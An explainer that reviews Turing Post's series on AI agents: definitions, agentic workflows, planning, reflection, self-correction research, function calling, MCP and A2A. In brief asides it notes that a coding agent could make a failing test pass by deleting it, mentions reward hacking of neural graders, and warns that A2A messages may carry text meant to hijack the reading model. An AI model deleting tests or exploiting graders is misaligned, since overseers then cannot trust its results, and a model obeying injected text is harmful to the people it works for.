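# Ksenia Se's Turing Post on AI agents and agentic workflows

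## Turing Post and what it calls an agent

Turing Post is an independent newsletter about artificial intelligence that Ksenia Se founded in 2022 and still edits. By autumn 2026 it counted more than 115,000 readers, including engineers, researchers, founders and technical managers. Its "about" page lists six editorial rules, the first of which is "Clarity over hype". Se shares the writing with two colleagues. Alyona Vert trained in aircraft control systems and joined in April 2024. Will Schenk runs the consultancy TheFocus.AI and writes with Se about how organisations adopt AI. The newsletter also publishes a weekly digest, "Froth on the Daydream", whose numbered issues are called FOD for short.

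In September 2024 Turing Post began a series on AI agents and "agentic workflows". An AI agent is, roughly, a program that acts toward a goal rather than only answering questions, though people in the field disagree about nearly everything beyond that. The series ran to 20 parts and ended with *The Agentic Stack, So Far?*, in which Turing Post listed the episodes and promised to return to the subject. Stephen Downes (2025), who shared the list with readers of the newsletter OLDaily, dates it July 7, 2025. In 2026 Turing Post was still publishing long explainers on agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

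The first episode began with open-endedness, a topic suggested by readers of the digest, before defining any terms. Open-endedness is a system's ability to keep producing new and unpredictable behaviour without preset limits. One example was Voyager, an agent from the chip maker NVIDIA that explored the game Minecraft. Voyager used GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces text, to write its own code, and it refined its skills by trial and error. The episode's boldest line, in the Hugging Face copy of *Open-endedness and AI Agents*, is "Without open-endedness, every agent is just a high-level automation tool." This is a judgment about which agents are interesting, not a definition of "agent". The second episode was a glossary. The third gave everyday examples of agents, which readers had asked for, and included a spam filter among them.

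Turing Post has revised pages on its own site since publication, but the copies it posted on Hugging Face, a site where AI developers share models and articles, keep earlier wording, so anyone quoting the series should check which version they have. On turingpost.com, the opening episode is now titled *What Is Open-Endedness in AI?* Its "Conclusion" is now headed "Open-Endedness and the Path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and it has new links to later articles, but the argument is the same. The third episode shows similar signs of revision. Its table of contents lists "Conclusion: A tapestry of intelligence", but the episode has no section of that name. Turing Post took on a search-optimisation strategist in 2026, which probably explains the new headings.

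### The definition and its categories

In the third episode, Turing Post classes all AI agents as autonomous agents, "defined by their capacity to operate independently". It says they "perceive their environment, make decisions, and take actions to achieve specific goals." The glossary, which survives in the Hugging Face copy of *Your Go-To Vocabulary to Navigate the World of AI Agents* (2024), has a slightly stronger definition, in which autonomous agents work "independently of human oversight".

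Within this broad definition, the glossary sorts agents in several ways. An intelligent agent learns and improves with experience. A rational agent aims for the best outcome it can reach with what it knows, so an agent that learns but still chooses badly is intelligent without being rational. Embodied agents have a physical form, like a drone or a robotic arm, while digital agents exist only in software. Assistants such as Siri handle many kinds of requests, while copilots help with one kind of work, as GitHub Copilot does by suggesting code. Bots are agents that repeat tasks by fixed rules, and most agents can do more than that.

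These labels overlap because they describe different aspects of an agent. One pair is about learning, another about bodies, and another about how the agent deals with people. A self-driving car is embodied and intelligent, and is presumably designed to be rational. Turing Post accepts this overlap, calling the field "less a strict hierarchy and more a Venn diagram", and adds that autonomy and the complexity of the task matter more than form.

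Copilots fit the definition less well. The glossary describes GitHub Copilot as suggesting snippets to a developer, who decides whether to keep them, so a human oversees every step. Either copilots are not agents or the definition does not require independence from oversight, and the glossary does not specify which.

Turing Post is more careful about its verbs. The third episode says that LLMs allow AI to "think*, research, revise, and improve iteratively", and the asterisk points to a note asking readers to imagine quotation marks around every anthropomorphising verb. "Think" here means that the model produces more text before its answer, and doesn't imply that it has a mind. A single note avoids the need to mark each verb, but it only helps readers who have seen it. The later Turing Post index of agent articles offers to explain how agents "work, think, and act autonomously" without an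 asterisk.

### Trying it on a spam filter and a toilet

The third episode's own examples are a fair test of the definition. A spam filter meets it because it perceives incoming mail, decides whether each message is junk and moves the junk to a folder, all toward a goal and without anyone approving each move. If it learns from the messages users mark, it is also an intelligent agent. A robot vacuum meets the definition too, and the glossary lists it under "simple agents", which follow fixed rules. Many vacuums now map the room and adjust their route, so whether the label fits depends on the model. A smart toilet that flushes when a sensor registers that the user has stood up has an environment, a rule, an action and a purpose. The definition gives little reason to exclude it or a thermostat.

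Kubernetes is software that runs applications across many computers, and its autoscaler starts or stops copies of an application as demand changes. The autoscaler easily qualifies as an agent, but Turing Post also presents it, along with the virtual machines Amazon rents out as EC2, as a present-day "self-replicating agent". This contradicts the series' own glossary, which defines such an agent as one that makes copies *of itself*. The autoscaler copies other software, and a separate service starts additional EC2 machines. One episode earlier, the glossary had called self-replicating agents "theoretical" and put their arrival at the end of 2025, on a timetable it credits to John Thompson, an AI executive at the consultancy EY. The series then applied the term to everyday cloud computing by loosening its meaning.

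The broad definition is still useful. It follows an old tradition, nearly matching the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It covers both robots and software. It also corrects the impression that agents arrived with ChatGPT, which seems to be Turing Post's main reason for using it, since the episode opens by telling readers that they have used agents for years.

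Turing Post's use of "agent" does not distinguish a system whose programmer settled every move in advance from one that works out its next move as it goes. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow with the amount of control a user hands over. A word that covers both a spam filter and a program with free access to someone's bank account does not indicate how much control that is. The third episode has a paragraph on levels of autonomy, from rule-based automation to full independence, and advises organisations to pick the level that suits them, but it offers no way to tell which level a given system is on. Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* provides one, a star rating for how much of the program the model controls. A model that only picks which tool to call ranks below one that decides whether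 to carry on with another step, and the top rating goes to a model that writes and runs new code.

### Two narrower definitions

In a January 2025 post adapted from the book *AI Engineering*, Chip Huyen starts as broadly as Turing Post, with Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent as something that perceives and acts. She then narrows it to AI agents, in which she says the AI is "the brain" that processes the task, plans a sequence of actions, and determines whether the task is done.

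Her example is a request to forecast three months of sales for a hat. The model determines that it needs past sales figures, then writes and runs a database query to get them. It determines that they aren't enough for a forecast, so it queries the database again for data on past marketing campaigns, a step nobody wrote into the program. It then makes the projection and stops.

In *Agents*, Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes a widely read blog, summarized Huyen's definition as an LLM that first makes a plan and then uses "tools in a loop until a goal is achieved". A tool here is any outside software the model can call. Willison also liked how Huyen related this to the textbook's thermostat, with tools that only read information serving as the sensors and tools that change something serving as the switch.

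Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024, defines agents differently. It divides "agentic systems" into workflows, in which LLMs and tools run "through predefined code paths", and agents, in which LLMs "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". The two differ in whether the programmer chooses the next step beforehand or the model chooses it at the time. In a note on the post, Willison praised it for settling on a definition at the start and keeping to it, because he complained that most people who talk about agents assume that everyone shares their definition.

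A short script might turn a product sheet into a French leaflet by calling a model three times, first to outline the leaflet, then to write it, and then to translate it. The code fixes the order of the calls, and the script stops after the third even if the leaflet is bad.

Under Turing Post's definition, this script is probably an agent. It takes in a document, decides what belongs in the outline, and produces a leaflet without supervision. The glossary accepts any digital space as an environment, so a product sheet probably counts. The script fits Huyen's first sentence but not her second, because the programmer, not the model, planned the sequence and decided when the work is finished. Her text isn't perfectly consistent on this, since she also counts systems that fetch documents before answering as agents, and many of those follow a fixed sequence. The script doesn't fit Willison's summary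 because it contains no loop. For Anthropic it is clearly a workflow, of a type the post calls prompt chaining. The post's examples of that type include writing an outline before a document and translating marketing copy.

The script would become an agent under all three definitions with one small change, letting the model choose after each draft whether to look up a missing detail, rewrite, or stop. This would make it less predictable. The original script always makes three calls, while the new one may make two or forty, and every extra step is another chance to go wrong. Huyen calculates that a model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets all of ten steps right about 60% of the time, and all of a hundred steps only 0.6% of the time. This assumes that the model never catches its own mistakes, though catching them is much of the point of a loop. A spam filter makes one decision per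 message, so its errors don't compound this way. For anyone building or buying these systems, this difference seems the strongest reason to prefer a narrower definition, and Anthropic's is the easiest to apply because a reader can check it against the code.

Usage has not settled since. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, keeps the company's distinction. But Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has an entry for the "state machine agent", whose workflows are constrained by rigid rules. Under Anthropic's scheme, that would most likely not be an agent.

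### Agentic workflows and the GPT-3.5 result

The series' other main term is "agentic workflow". Turing Post uses it for a structured, repeated process that replaces the single prompt. The system splits a task into parts, works on them with outside tools, and revises the result based on feedback, sometimes with several agents sharing the job. The idea comes largely from Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. His *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection* describes prompting the LLM several times so that it can build up to a better output step by step. To write an essay, for example, the LLM might outline it, decide what to search for, write a draft, read it critically and revise it.

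"Workflow" is easy to misread because Turing Post's "agentic workflow" covers both of Anthropic's kinds of system, while Anthropic uses "workflow" only for the kind that is *not* an agent. Lee (2026), in the university lecture *Agentic Architectures*, uses "agentic workflow" in a sense close to Anthropic's "workflow", recommending that builders break the work into predetermined code paths. Nearly everyone would call the leaflet script an agentic workflow, but few would call it an agent.

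The third episode cites "Andrew Ng's research" to show what such workflows can do. According to the episode, GPT-3.5 in an agentic framework outperformed GPT-4 answering once "by 10-40% on certain tasks". GPT-3.5 was the older and weaker OpenAI model, so the result would be striking if correct.

The original, Ng's March 2024 letter *Agentic Design Patterns Part 1*, does not give this range. It reports three scores on the HumanEval test, which his team took from other groups' published work. GPT-3.5 answering once got 48.1%, GPT-4 answering once got 67.0%, and GPT-3.5 "wrapped in an agent loop" got up to 95.1%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written programming problems, each with a set of automatic checks. The rise from 67.0% to 95.1% is 28 percentage points, or 42% in relative terms, which may be where the "40" came from.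 The lower figure is harder to trace, though it isn't absurd. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, lists GPT-3.5 in four different agentic set-ups with scores from 70.5% to 90.2%, which are relative gains of about 5% to 35% over Ng's figure for GPT-4.

Ng and Turing Post should both have treated the 95.1% figure more carefully. Ng's letter doesn't name the system behind it, but the figure matches one in *Debug like a Human* (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024), a paper from the month before. The paper's debugger runs a faulty program on a test it has failed, divides the run into short blocks of code, and records the value of every variable after each block. It then prompts the model to identify the faulty block and rewrite the program, for up to ten rounds. GPT-3.5 did reach 95.1% this way, but it was repairing programs from Reflexion, a stronger system that had already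 scored 91.5%, so GPT-3.5 fixed only about six of the 164 problems.

When GPT-3.5 debugged programs that it had written itself, its score rose from 73.8% to 82.9%. That is about fifteen more problems solved, a real gain for a loop around an unchanged model. A newer version of GPT-4 still did better in the same experiment, scoring 87.2% with one attempt and no debugger. Zhong and colleagues also tried the debugger on StarCoder, a much weaker model, which gained 0.6 points on HumanEval, or one problem. A loop helps a model that can use the feedback. Programming suits loops unusually well because a failed test is less ambiguous than a weak paragraph.

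Both models are now long out of date, and HumanEval soon stopped being useful for distinguishing between good systems. The same survey reports that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, scored 94.5% in one agentic set-up. Ng's broader prediction, that iteration would matter at least as much as the next generation of models, has held up better than the number attached to it. In June 2026 his newsletter, The Batch (2026), published a letter on "loop engineering", by then a buzzphrase among people who build software with agents. In it he described the loops he uses to develop new products.

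## The six components of an agent, and how planning and reflection work

Turing Post defines an agent by what it does, and the fifth episode of its series, *What Are the Core Components of an AI Agent?*, lists six components. Profiling gives the agent its role, aims and limits. Knowledge is the information available to the agent before it starts work, such as a legal database or the facts a language model absorbed in training. Memory holds what happened in earlier steps and sessions. Reasoning and planning turn a goal into an ordered set of steps, and actions carry out those steps by calling software or hardware. Reflection is the agent's review of the outcome.

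Each component feeds the next in that order, and the results of reflection go back into memory and planning for the next round. Perception comes first in Turing Post's definition of an agent but is missing from the list. Presumably it belongs with actions, since an agent that runs a search also gets the results back. Turing Post's older copy on Hugging Face, *Building Blocks of Agentic Systems*, has the same six components and descriptions under different headings.

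### Knowledge, memory and Ng's four patterns

Turing Post defines knowledge as general facts, concepts and rules about the world, and memory as what comes from the agent's own interactions, such as a user's earlier requests and how they turned out. The two categories overlap, because Turing Post equates the knowledge base with "semantic memory" but also lists semantic memory as a part of memory. A workable test is whether the item would exist if this agent had never run. By that test, the rules of Python are knowledge, and a note that a certain customer wants invoices in euros is memory. The difference matters to builders because they can read, correct or delete a stored note far more easily than a fact the model learned in training.

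Andrew Ng's four design patterns, which he repeats in *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection*, are reflection, tool use, planning and multi-agent collaboration. Reflection and planning match Turing Post's components. Tool use is narrower than actions, which also include moving a robot or replying to a user. Multi-agent collaboration has no component of its own, though Turing Post mentions it under reflection, where one agent writes and another criticises. Ng's list has no counterpart to profiling, knowledge or memory. Ng lists techniques a builder can add to improve output, while Turing Post lists the parts of a finished agent. A system can work without any one of Ng's patterns, but an agent can't do anything without both knowledge and actions.

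### One bug, two attempts

Suppose a coding agent has to repair a function that splits a bill between several people. A test expects 1,000 cents split three ways to give 334, 333 and 333, and it fails. The agent's work might look like this:

| Stage | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1 | Find out what fails. | Run the test. | The function returns 333, 333, 333. One cent is missing. |
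| Attempt 1 | The function rounds each share down. Rounding up should recover the cent. | Change the rounding and run the test. | The function returns 334, 334, 334, which is two cents too many. |
| Lesson | Rounding every share the same way can't preserve the total. Round down, then hand out the leftover cents one at a time. | Save this note. | None |
| Attempt 2 | The note rules out another change of rounding. One cent is left over. | Rewrite the function as the note describes and run the test. | The function returns 334, 333, 333. The test passes. |

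Profiling here is the instruction to repair the function and leave the tests alone. Without the restriction on tests, the agent could "fix" the problem by deleting the test. The model's knowledge covers Python and arithmetic. Memory holds the record of the first attempt and, later, the note produced by reflection. Planning happens in the thoughts that choose the next step, and actions are the edits and test runs. The reflection note steers the second attempt away from rounding. The test showed that the first attempt was wrong, so the model didn't have to work that out itself.

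### Three ways to plan

In the eleventh episode, Turing Post describes three ways for an agent to plan. The oldest is classical planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The planner needs a formal description of every action, including what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. Programmers usually write these descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A delivery problem might have actions for loading a truck, driving it between connected cities and unloading it.

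Few users can write PDDL, so a language model can do it for them. *LLM+P* (2023) introduced a system in which the model translates a request into PDDL, a classical planner solves the problem, and the model translates the solution back into ordinary language. The plan is correct for the problem as described, and with some planners it is also the best possible plan. But the description must be right, as Turing Post notes. If it leaves out a closed road, the planner may send the truck down that road. A mistake in the model's translation would cause the same kind of problem.

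In 2023 the planner was essential because the language models in the *LLM+P* experiments failed to produce even workable plans for most problems. It is no longer essential. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models and planners on 360 new problems from eight domains. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the best classical planner, which solved 234. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231. Planners still have the advantage that they typically need only seconds on one ordinary processor core, and some can guarantee the shortest plan.

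How much a planner helps now depends on the model. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), adding one raised GPT-5-mini's average on the PlanBench test from 76.6% to 91.6%, but Gemini-3-flash scored about 97% with or without it. The Gemini result may not hold for harder problems, because PlanBench is fairly easy. Its block-stacking problems have at most five blocks, while those of Corrêa and colleagues have up to 477.

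The second method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Turing Post uses DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as its example. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first version, R1-Zero, learned from problems with checkable answers. For each question it generated 16 responses. A program compared each final answer with the correct one, or ran the code on test cases, and gave a reward. Training then used each response's "advantage", its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

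*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

If four of the 16 responses are right and earn 1 point each, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, ignoring a second reward for correct formatting. A right response then has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58, so training makes the right ones more likely. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

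Turing Post concludes that DeepSeek improved reasoning "without requiring vast supervised datasets". This is true of R1-Zero, which was trained without worked examples. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added more training stages for R1. One of them used a large dataset, about 800,000 selected samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The model had generated many of these samples itself, so people did not have to write them all.

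Reinforcement learning needs no formal description of the world, but according to Turing Post, it doesn't guarantee the best plan and takes many trials. R1-Zero's training, for example, took 10,400 steps with 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses. The reward also has to be hard to cheat. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade reasoning because models learn to exploit such graders, a problem known as reward hacking.

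R1 is an odd example of planning, because a model solving an equation has no outside world to act in. Turing Post connects reasoning to planning by treating each reasoning step as an action. Corrêa and colleagues found that R1 did worse than classical planners on actual planning problems. It solved 157 of 360 problems, and only 93 when the names were scrambled, while the weakest of their three classical planners solved 204.

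Hierarchical planning, the third method, breaks a large task into smaller ones and fills in the details later. In Turing Post's example, making dinner is divided into cooking pasta and preparing a sauce, and then into steps like boiling water. A language model can do this by writing an outline and working through it. If one part fails, the agent can replan that part and keep the rest, and a person can often see which step went wrong. Turing Post doesn't mention any drawbacks, but a bad division at the top spoils everything below it, and parts that look separate may need the same stove at the same time.

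The episode's introduction now also mentions the "research-plan-implement" loop that teams use for coding agents. The agent first studies the code, then writes a plan, and can't edit anything until the plan is finished. For the bill-splitting function, the agent would work out where the cents go before changing the rounding, which might have avoided the first failure. The pause is also a natural point for a person to check the plan. The page's closing advice on reliable plans includes "independent checks", which are very important for reflection.

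### ReAct and Reflexion

The twelfth episode presents two methods of reflection. ReAct, short for "reason" and "act", works within a single attempt. The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation and writes another thought, as in each attempt in the table above. A thought changes nothing outside the model, but it stays in the text that the model reads before its next action. Reflexion works between attempts. One copy of the model acts, an evaluator scores the result, and another copy writes a lesson about what went wrong. The next attempt starts with that lesson in memory. Reflexion often uses ReAct within each attempt.

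Turing Post reports that ReAct improved success rates over earlier methods by 34 points on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, and by 10 on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It also says, in the same sentence, that ReAct beat agents that only acted or only reasoned. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compares the method with several baselines, and the size of the gain depends on the baseline. On ALFWorld, ReAct completed 71% of games with the best of six prompts and 57% on average. The 34 points are its lead over BUTLER, an older system that learned from expert play and completed 37%. The same language model acting without written thoughts completed 45% with its best prompt, so the thoughts added at most 26 points. On WebShop, ReAct succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 28.7% to 29.1% for the older systems. Human experts reached 59.6%. Neither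 test included a model that only reasoned. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia, such a model scored 29.4%, slightly better than ReAct's 27.4%.

Even the 26 points may not come from alternating thoughts with actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced ReAct's performance on such tasks to how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, could hurt performance. This fits the original design, where each ALFWorld prompt contained two worked games of the same type the model had to play.

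Turing Post reports that Reflexion scored 91% on the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone, and completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks. Both results match those in *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). The 80% is GPT-4's score with a single attempt. In the Reflexion runs, GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each problem and revised its program when any failed. HumanEval's official tests were used only for the final score, so the model had no access to the answers.

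Reflexion is also fragile because the model writes its own tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%. Shinn and colleagues found that 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests on MBPP were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Reflexion doesn't revise a program once it passes those tests, so these errors remain. They also removed parts of the method on 50 hard problems in the language Rust. GPT-4 solved 60% alone, 60% with tests but no written reflection, and 68% with both. With reflection but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it kept editing programs that were already correct. These gaps are only four problems each, but they suggest that reflection needs feedback, such as test results, to be useful.

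The ALFWorld result also depended on outside help, although Turing Post attributes it to "self-evaluation feedback". In the 130-task run, a hand-written rule triggered reflection when the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions, and the game reported success. The comparison was otherwise fair, since the baseline agent could also start over, but without written lessons. The baseline agent stopped improving after six or seven trials.

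Some of those lessons are quite specific. In one published example, the agent fails to examine a mug under a desk lamp, records that the lamp is on desk 1, and succeeds on its second attempt in the same room. That lesson would be useless in another house, so it falls far short of the "continuous learning" that Turing Post associates with reflection. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) pursues that harder goal by training a model to write instructions for future tasks, though the training reward still comes from replaying earlier tasks.

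The episode doesn't mention that Reflexion failed on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues tried it on 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections weren't helpful. They concluded that the method struggles with tasks that require very diverse exploration. In ALFWorld the agent can see which actions are possible, but in WebShop it has to come up with a different search when the results are poor.

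### Can a model correct itself unaided?

Turing Post credits Ng with the view that reflection lets AI correct itself "without always needing external feedback". Ng is more cautious in his letter *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection*, where he writes that asking the model for criticism "sometimes" leads it to spot problems, and suggests adding unit tests or web searches to check the output.

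The main objection to reflection was published more than a year before the episode. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% on a commonsense test after one round. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop the models from revising what was already right, scores rose, and GPT-4 reached 97.5% on GSM8K. They argued that earlier successes, including Reflexion's, had relied on this kind of help. The criticism applies to Reflexion's question-answering results, where the answer key determined when to try again, but not to its HumanEval results.

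One reply is that models can learn to reflect better. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had small models write a reflection after each failure and try again. If the second attempt succeeded, training rewarded only the words of the reflection. One task was to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Before training, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 31.7% on the first try and 38.0% with a reflection and a second try. After training, it scored 41.6% and 50.3%. This is an improvement, but it doesn't answer Huang and colleagues, because the model still relied on a checking program to identify its failures. It retried only the answers that were wrong, so the second score could not be lower than the first.

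Training also helps on WebShop, though less than elsewhere. In *R³L* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model improved on its first attempt in 73.9% of retries on ALFWorld and 36.5% on WebShop, averaged over training. The environment again supplied the score.

Turing Post makes the stronger claim that DeepSeek-R1 learned to recognise and correct mistakes mid-reasoning. DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which R1-Zero wrote "wait" and started again. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such moments in more than a million reasoning traces from smaller models they had trained similarly. Changes of approach appeared in about 6.3% of traces, did not become more common with training, and usually went with lower accuracy. They didn't test R1 itself, so its corrections may be better, but the word "wait" is weak evidence that a model has corrected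 a mistake.

Results from models with no special training in reflection are the better defence of Turing Post. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models without outside feedback. The largest gains came on logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. Revising turned correct answers into wrong ones on at most 2.1% of all these puzzles. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, two of the five models did slightly worse after revising. The "cannot" in the title of Huang and colleagues' paper is therefore out of date, at least for answers a model can check by reading them.

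Revision is still risky elsewhere. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models and found that revising lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K. The net effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with:

change in accuracy = (share wrong × recovery rate) − (share right × harm rate)

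The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers for every wrong one. If revision makes 3% of the right answers wrong, it must fix 57% of the wrong ones to break even. This helps explain how GPT-4's score on GSM8K could fall after revision in 2023, and why good models often gain little from revising their answers.

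Turing Post's claim is defensible as worded, since "without always needing" allows for exceptions. Its broader conclusion, that looking back "improves performance" in code, games and creative writing, is too strong. The episode omits the drop on MBPP and the WebShop failure, and its reading list has no paper critical of self-correction. It does acknowledge that "not all reflections are useful", and it predicts that future systems will reflect only when they are uncertain.

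That prediction has some support. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that prompting a model to reconsider when it was uncertain raised its accuracy on a mathematics test by 8.4 points. Zhang trained a filter to choose which answers to revise. On BoolQ, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.8% to 86.0%, while revising every answer would have lowered it to 72.3%. On a causal reasoning test, though, another model scored 56.1% with the filter and would have scored 83.7% by revising every answer.

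## Tools, protocols and systems of many agents

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs other software to carry out its actions. In its thirteenth episode, Turing Post explains the usual arrangement, function calling. The developer gives the model a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. If a manager asks how many support tickets are open, the model writes a structured request such as `{"name": "get_open_tickets"}`. The program that runs the agent recognises the request, queries the company's database and adds the result, say 42, to the text the model reads next. The model then answers that 42 tickets are open.

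The model never accesses the database directly, and the program can check, delay or refuse any call before running it. Most safeguards depend on this separation. The episode advises builders to decide which actions the agent may take alone, which need a user's approval and which it may never take. It recommends taking particular care with payments, emails and file deletion, and logging every call.

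Before models could make structured calls, they wrote commands into ordinary text, and the software had to find them. The older copy of Turing Post's episode *Action! How AI Agents Execute Tasks with UI and API Tools*, on Hugging Face, credits structured calls with making tool use "reliable". They make the format reliable, but a correctly formatted call can still do the wrong thing, such as refund the wrong customer.

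### Programming interfaces and screens

An agent can act through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others, or operate the screen by clicking and typing as a person would. Turing Post prefers APIs where they exist because they are faster and return exact data. Operating the screen is for older software with no API, but a change of layout can break the agent's routine.

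The episode also suggests using agents that work through the on-screen interface for websites whose terms forbid scraping, since these agents "inherently comply with front-end usage policies". This is bad advice, because those terms often forbid any automated access, including by agents that click through a site.

Agents have become much better at using screens since the episode first appeared. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, OpenAI reported 38.1% for its screen-using agent in early 2025, compared with 72.4% for people. Stanford's lecture slides *Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) list 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, but unreliability is a weaker reason to avoid screen use than it was.

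### MCP

With function calling, developers have to write the code behind each function again for each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises that code. Hugging Face's *Introduction to Model Context Protocol* places MCP between the agent and "everything else: files, databases, APIs, services".

A small program called an MCP server wraps each tool or data source, and the AI application contains a client that connects to it. The server can offer tools (functions the model may call), resources (data such as files) and prompts (ready-made templates). The client requests the list of tools and passes their descriptions to the model. When the model writes a call, the client forwards it to the server and returns the result. The model still uses function calling to make these requests, so MCP works with function calling, though the episode's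 "2026 Update" could give the impression that they are alternatives.

Turing Post describes MCP as turning an "N×M" problem into an "N+M" one. Connecting each of ten AI applications to each of thirty tools would otherwise take 300 separate connectors. With MCP, it takes ten clients and thirty servers, or 40 pieces of software.

The fourteenth episode overstates what agents can discover automatically. It describes agents that "automatically detect available MCP servers", but under its own instructions, the user has to install a server and add it to the application. The client automatically discovers only the tools on a server that someone has already connected.

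The rest of the assessment of MCP is sensible. Turing Post calls MCP an integration layer and says it is not an "agent brain", because something else must decide when and why to use a tool. It warns that servers take work to maintain, that models may choose badly among many tools, and that an agent with one or two simple APIs doesn't need the protocol.

The page's description of wider MCP adoption as "uncertain" is out of date. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, as TechTalks' *What is Model Context Protocol (MCP)?* (2025) reported that month, and a newer FAQ further down the page explains how ChatGPT uses it. The revised thirteenth episode calls MCP "the standard layer for broad tool integration", which better describes its position in 2026.

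### A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Unlike MCP, it is meant to let an agent hand work to one that another company built on a different framework, without seeing inside it.

Turing Post explains A2A with the example of an agent, Alpha, that needs a sales chart. Alpha first reads another agent's Agent Card, a public file that lists the agent's skills, accepted formats, security requirements and address. Alpha then sends this agent, Beta, a message describing the chart. Beta could reply at once, but the chart takes time, so it creates a task with an ID and a status. If Alpha hasn't specified which regions to include, Beta changes the status to "input-required" and Alpha sends the missing detail. When the chart is finished, Beta marks the task as completed and returns the chart as an "artifact", the protocol's term for a finished result.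 The A2A Project cites Microsoft's Asha Sharma, who said that A2A lets agents exchange context without exchanging code or credentials.

The two protocols can work together. Beta might use MCP to fetch the sales figures, and this would be invisible to Alpha. Whether to offer a service as a tool or as an agent is partly the builder's choice, and Turing Post's broad definition of an agent doesn't help in making it. A more practical test is whether the service may need to ask the caller a question. The seventeenth episode calls it "highly unlikely" that A2A will absorb MCP's role.

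Turing Post originally titled that episode "What is A2A and why is it – still! – underappreciated?" The current page is labelled as updated in September 2026 and keeps the original argument as history, a better practice than the unmarked changes elsewhere in the series. Turing Post reported in the update that Google had given A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, and that version 1.0 had come out on March 12, 2026. More than 150 organisations supported it. IBM's competing protocol had also merged into A2A, according to DeepLearning.AI's course announcement, *New course! Enroll in A2A*.

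In its revised assessment, Turing Post calls A2A "protocol glue". It makes communication easier without making either agent more capable, and two mediocre agents may just pass a task back and forth. Turing Post also notes that being listed as a supporter doesn't guarantee that a company's agents will work with anyone else's. Its strongest warning is that A2A can verify who signed an Agent Card but can't determine whether that agent is honest. The receiving system should therefore treat every card, message and artifact as untrusted input, because any of them could contain text meant to hijack the model that reads it.

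### When several agents beat one

In the third episode, Turing Post calls multi-agent systems the "pinnacle" of agentic workflows. It argues that dividing a complex job among agents makes each part easier to control, test and maintain, and lets some parts run in parallel. Its example uses AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building such systems, to fill in questionnaires. One agent answers the questions, another checks the answers, a third verifies the links and a fourth manages the process. Turing Post says this "ensures more reliable and comprehensive responses" than a single agent would give, but offers no measurements. It also warns that the random behaviour of LLM agents raises the risk of errors.

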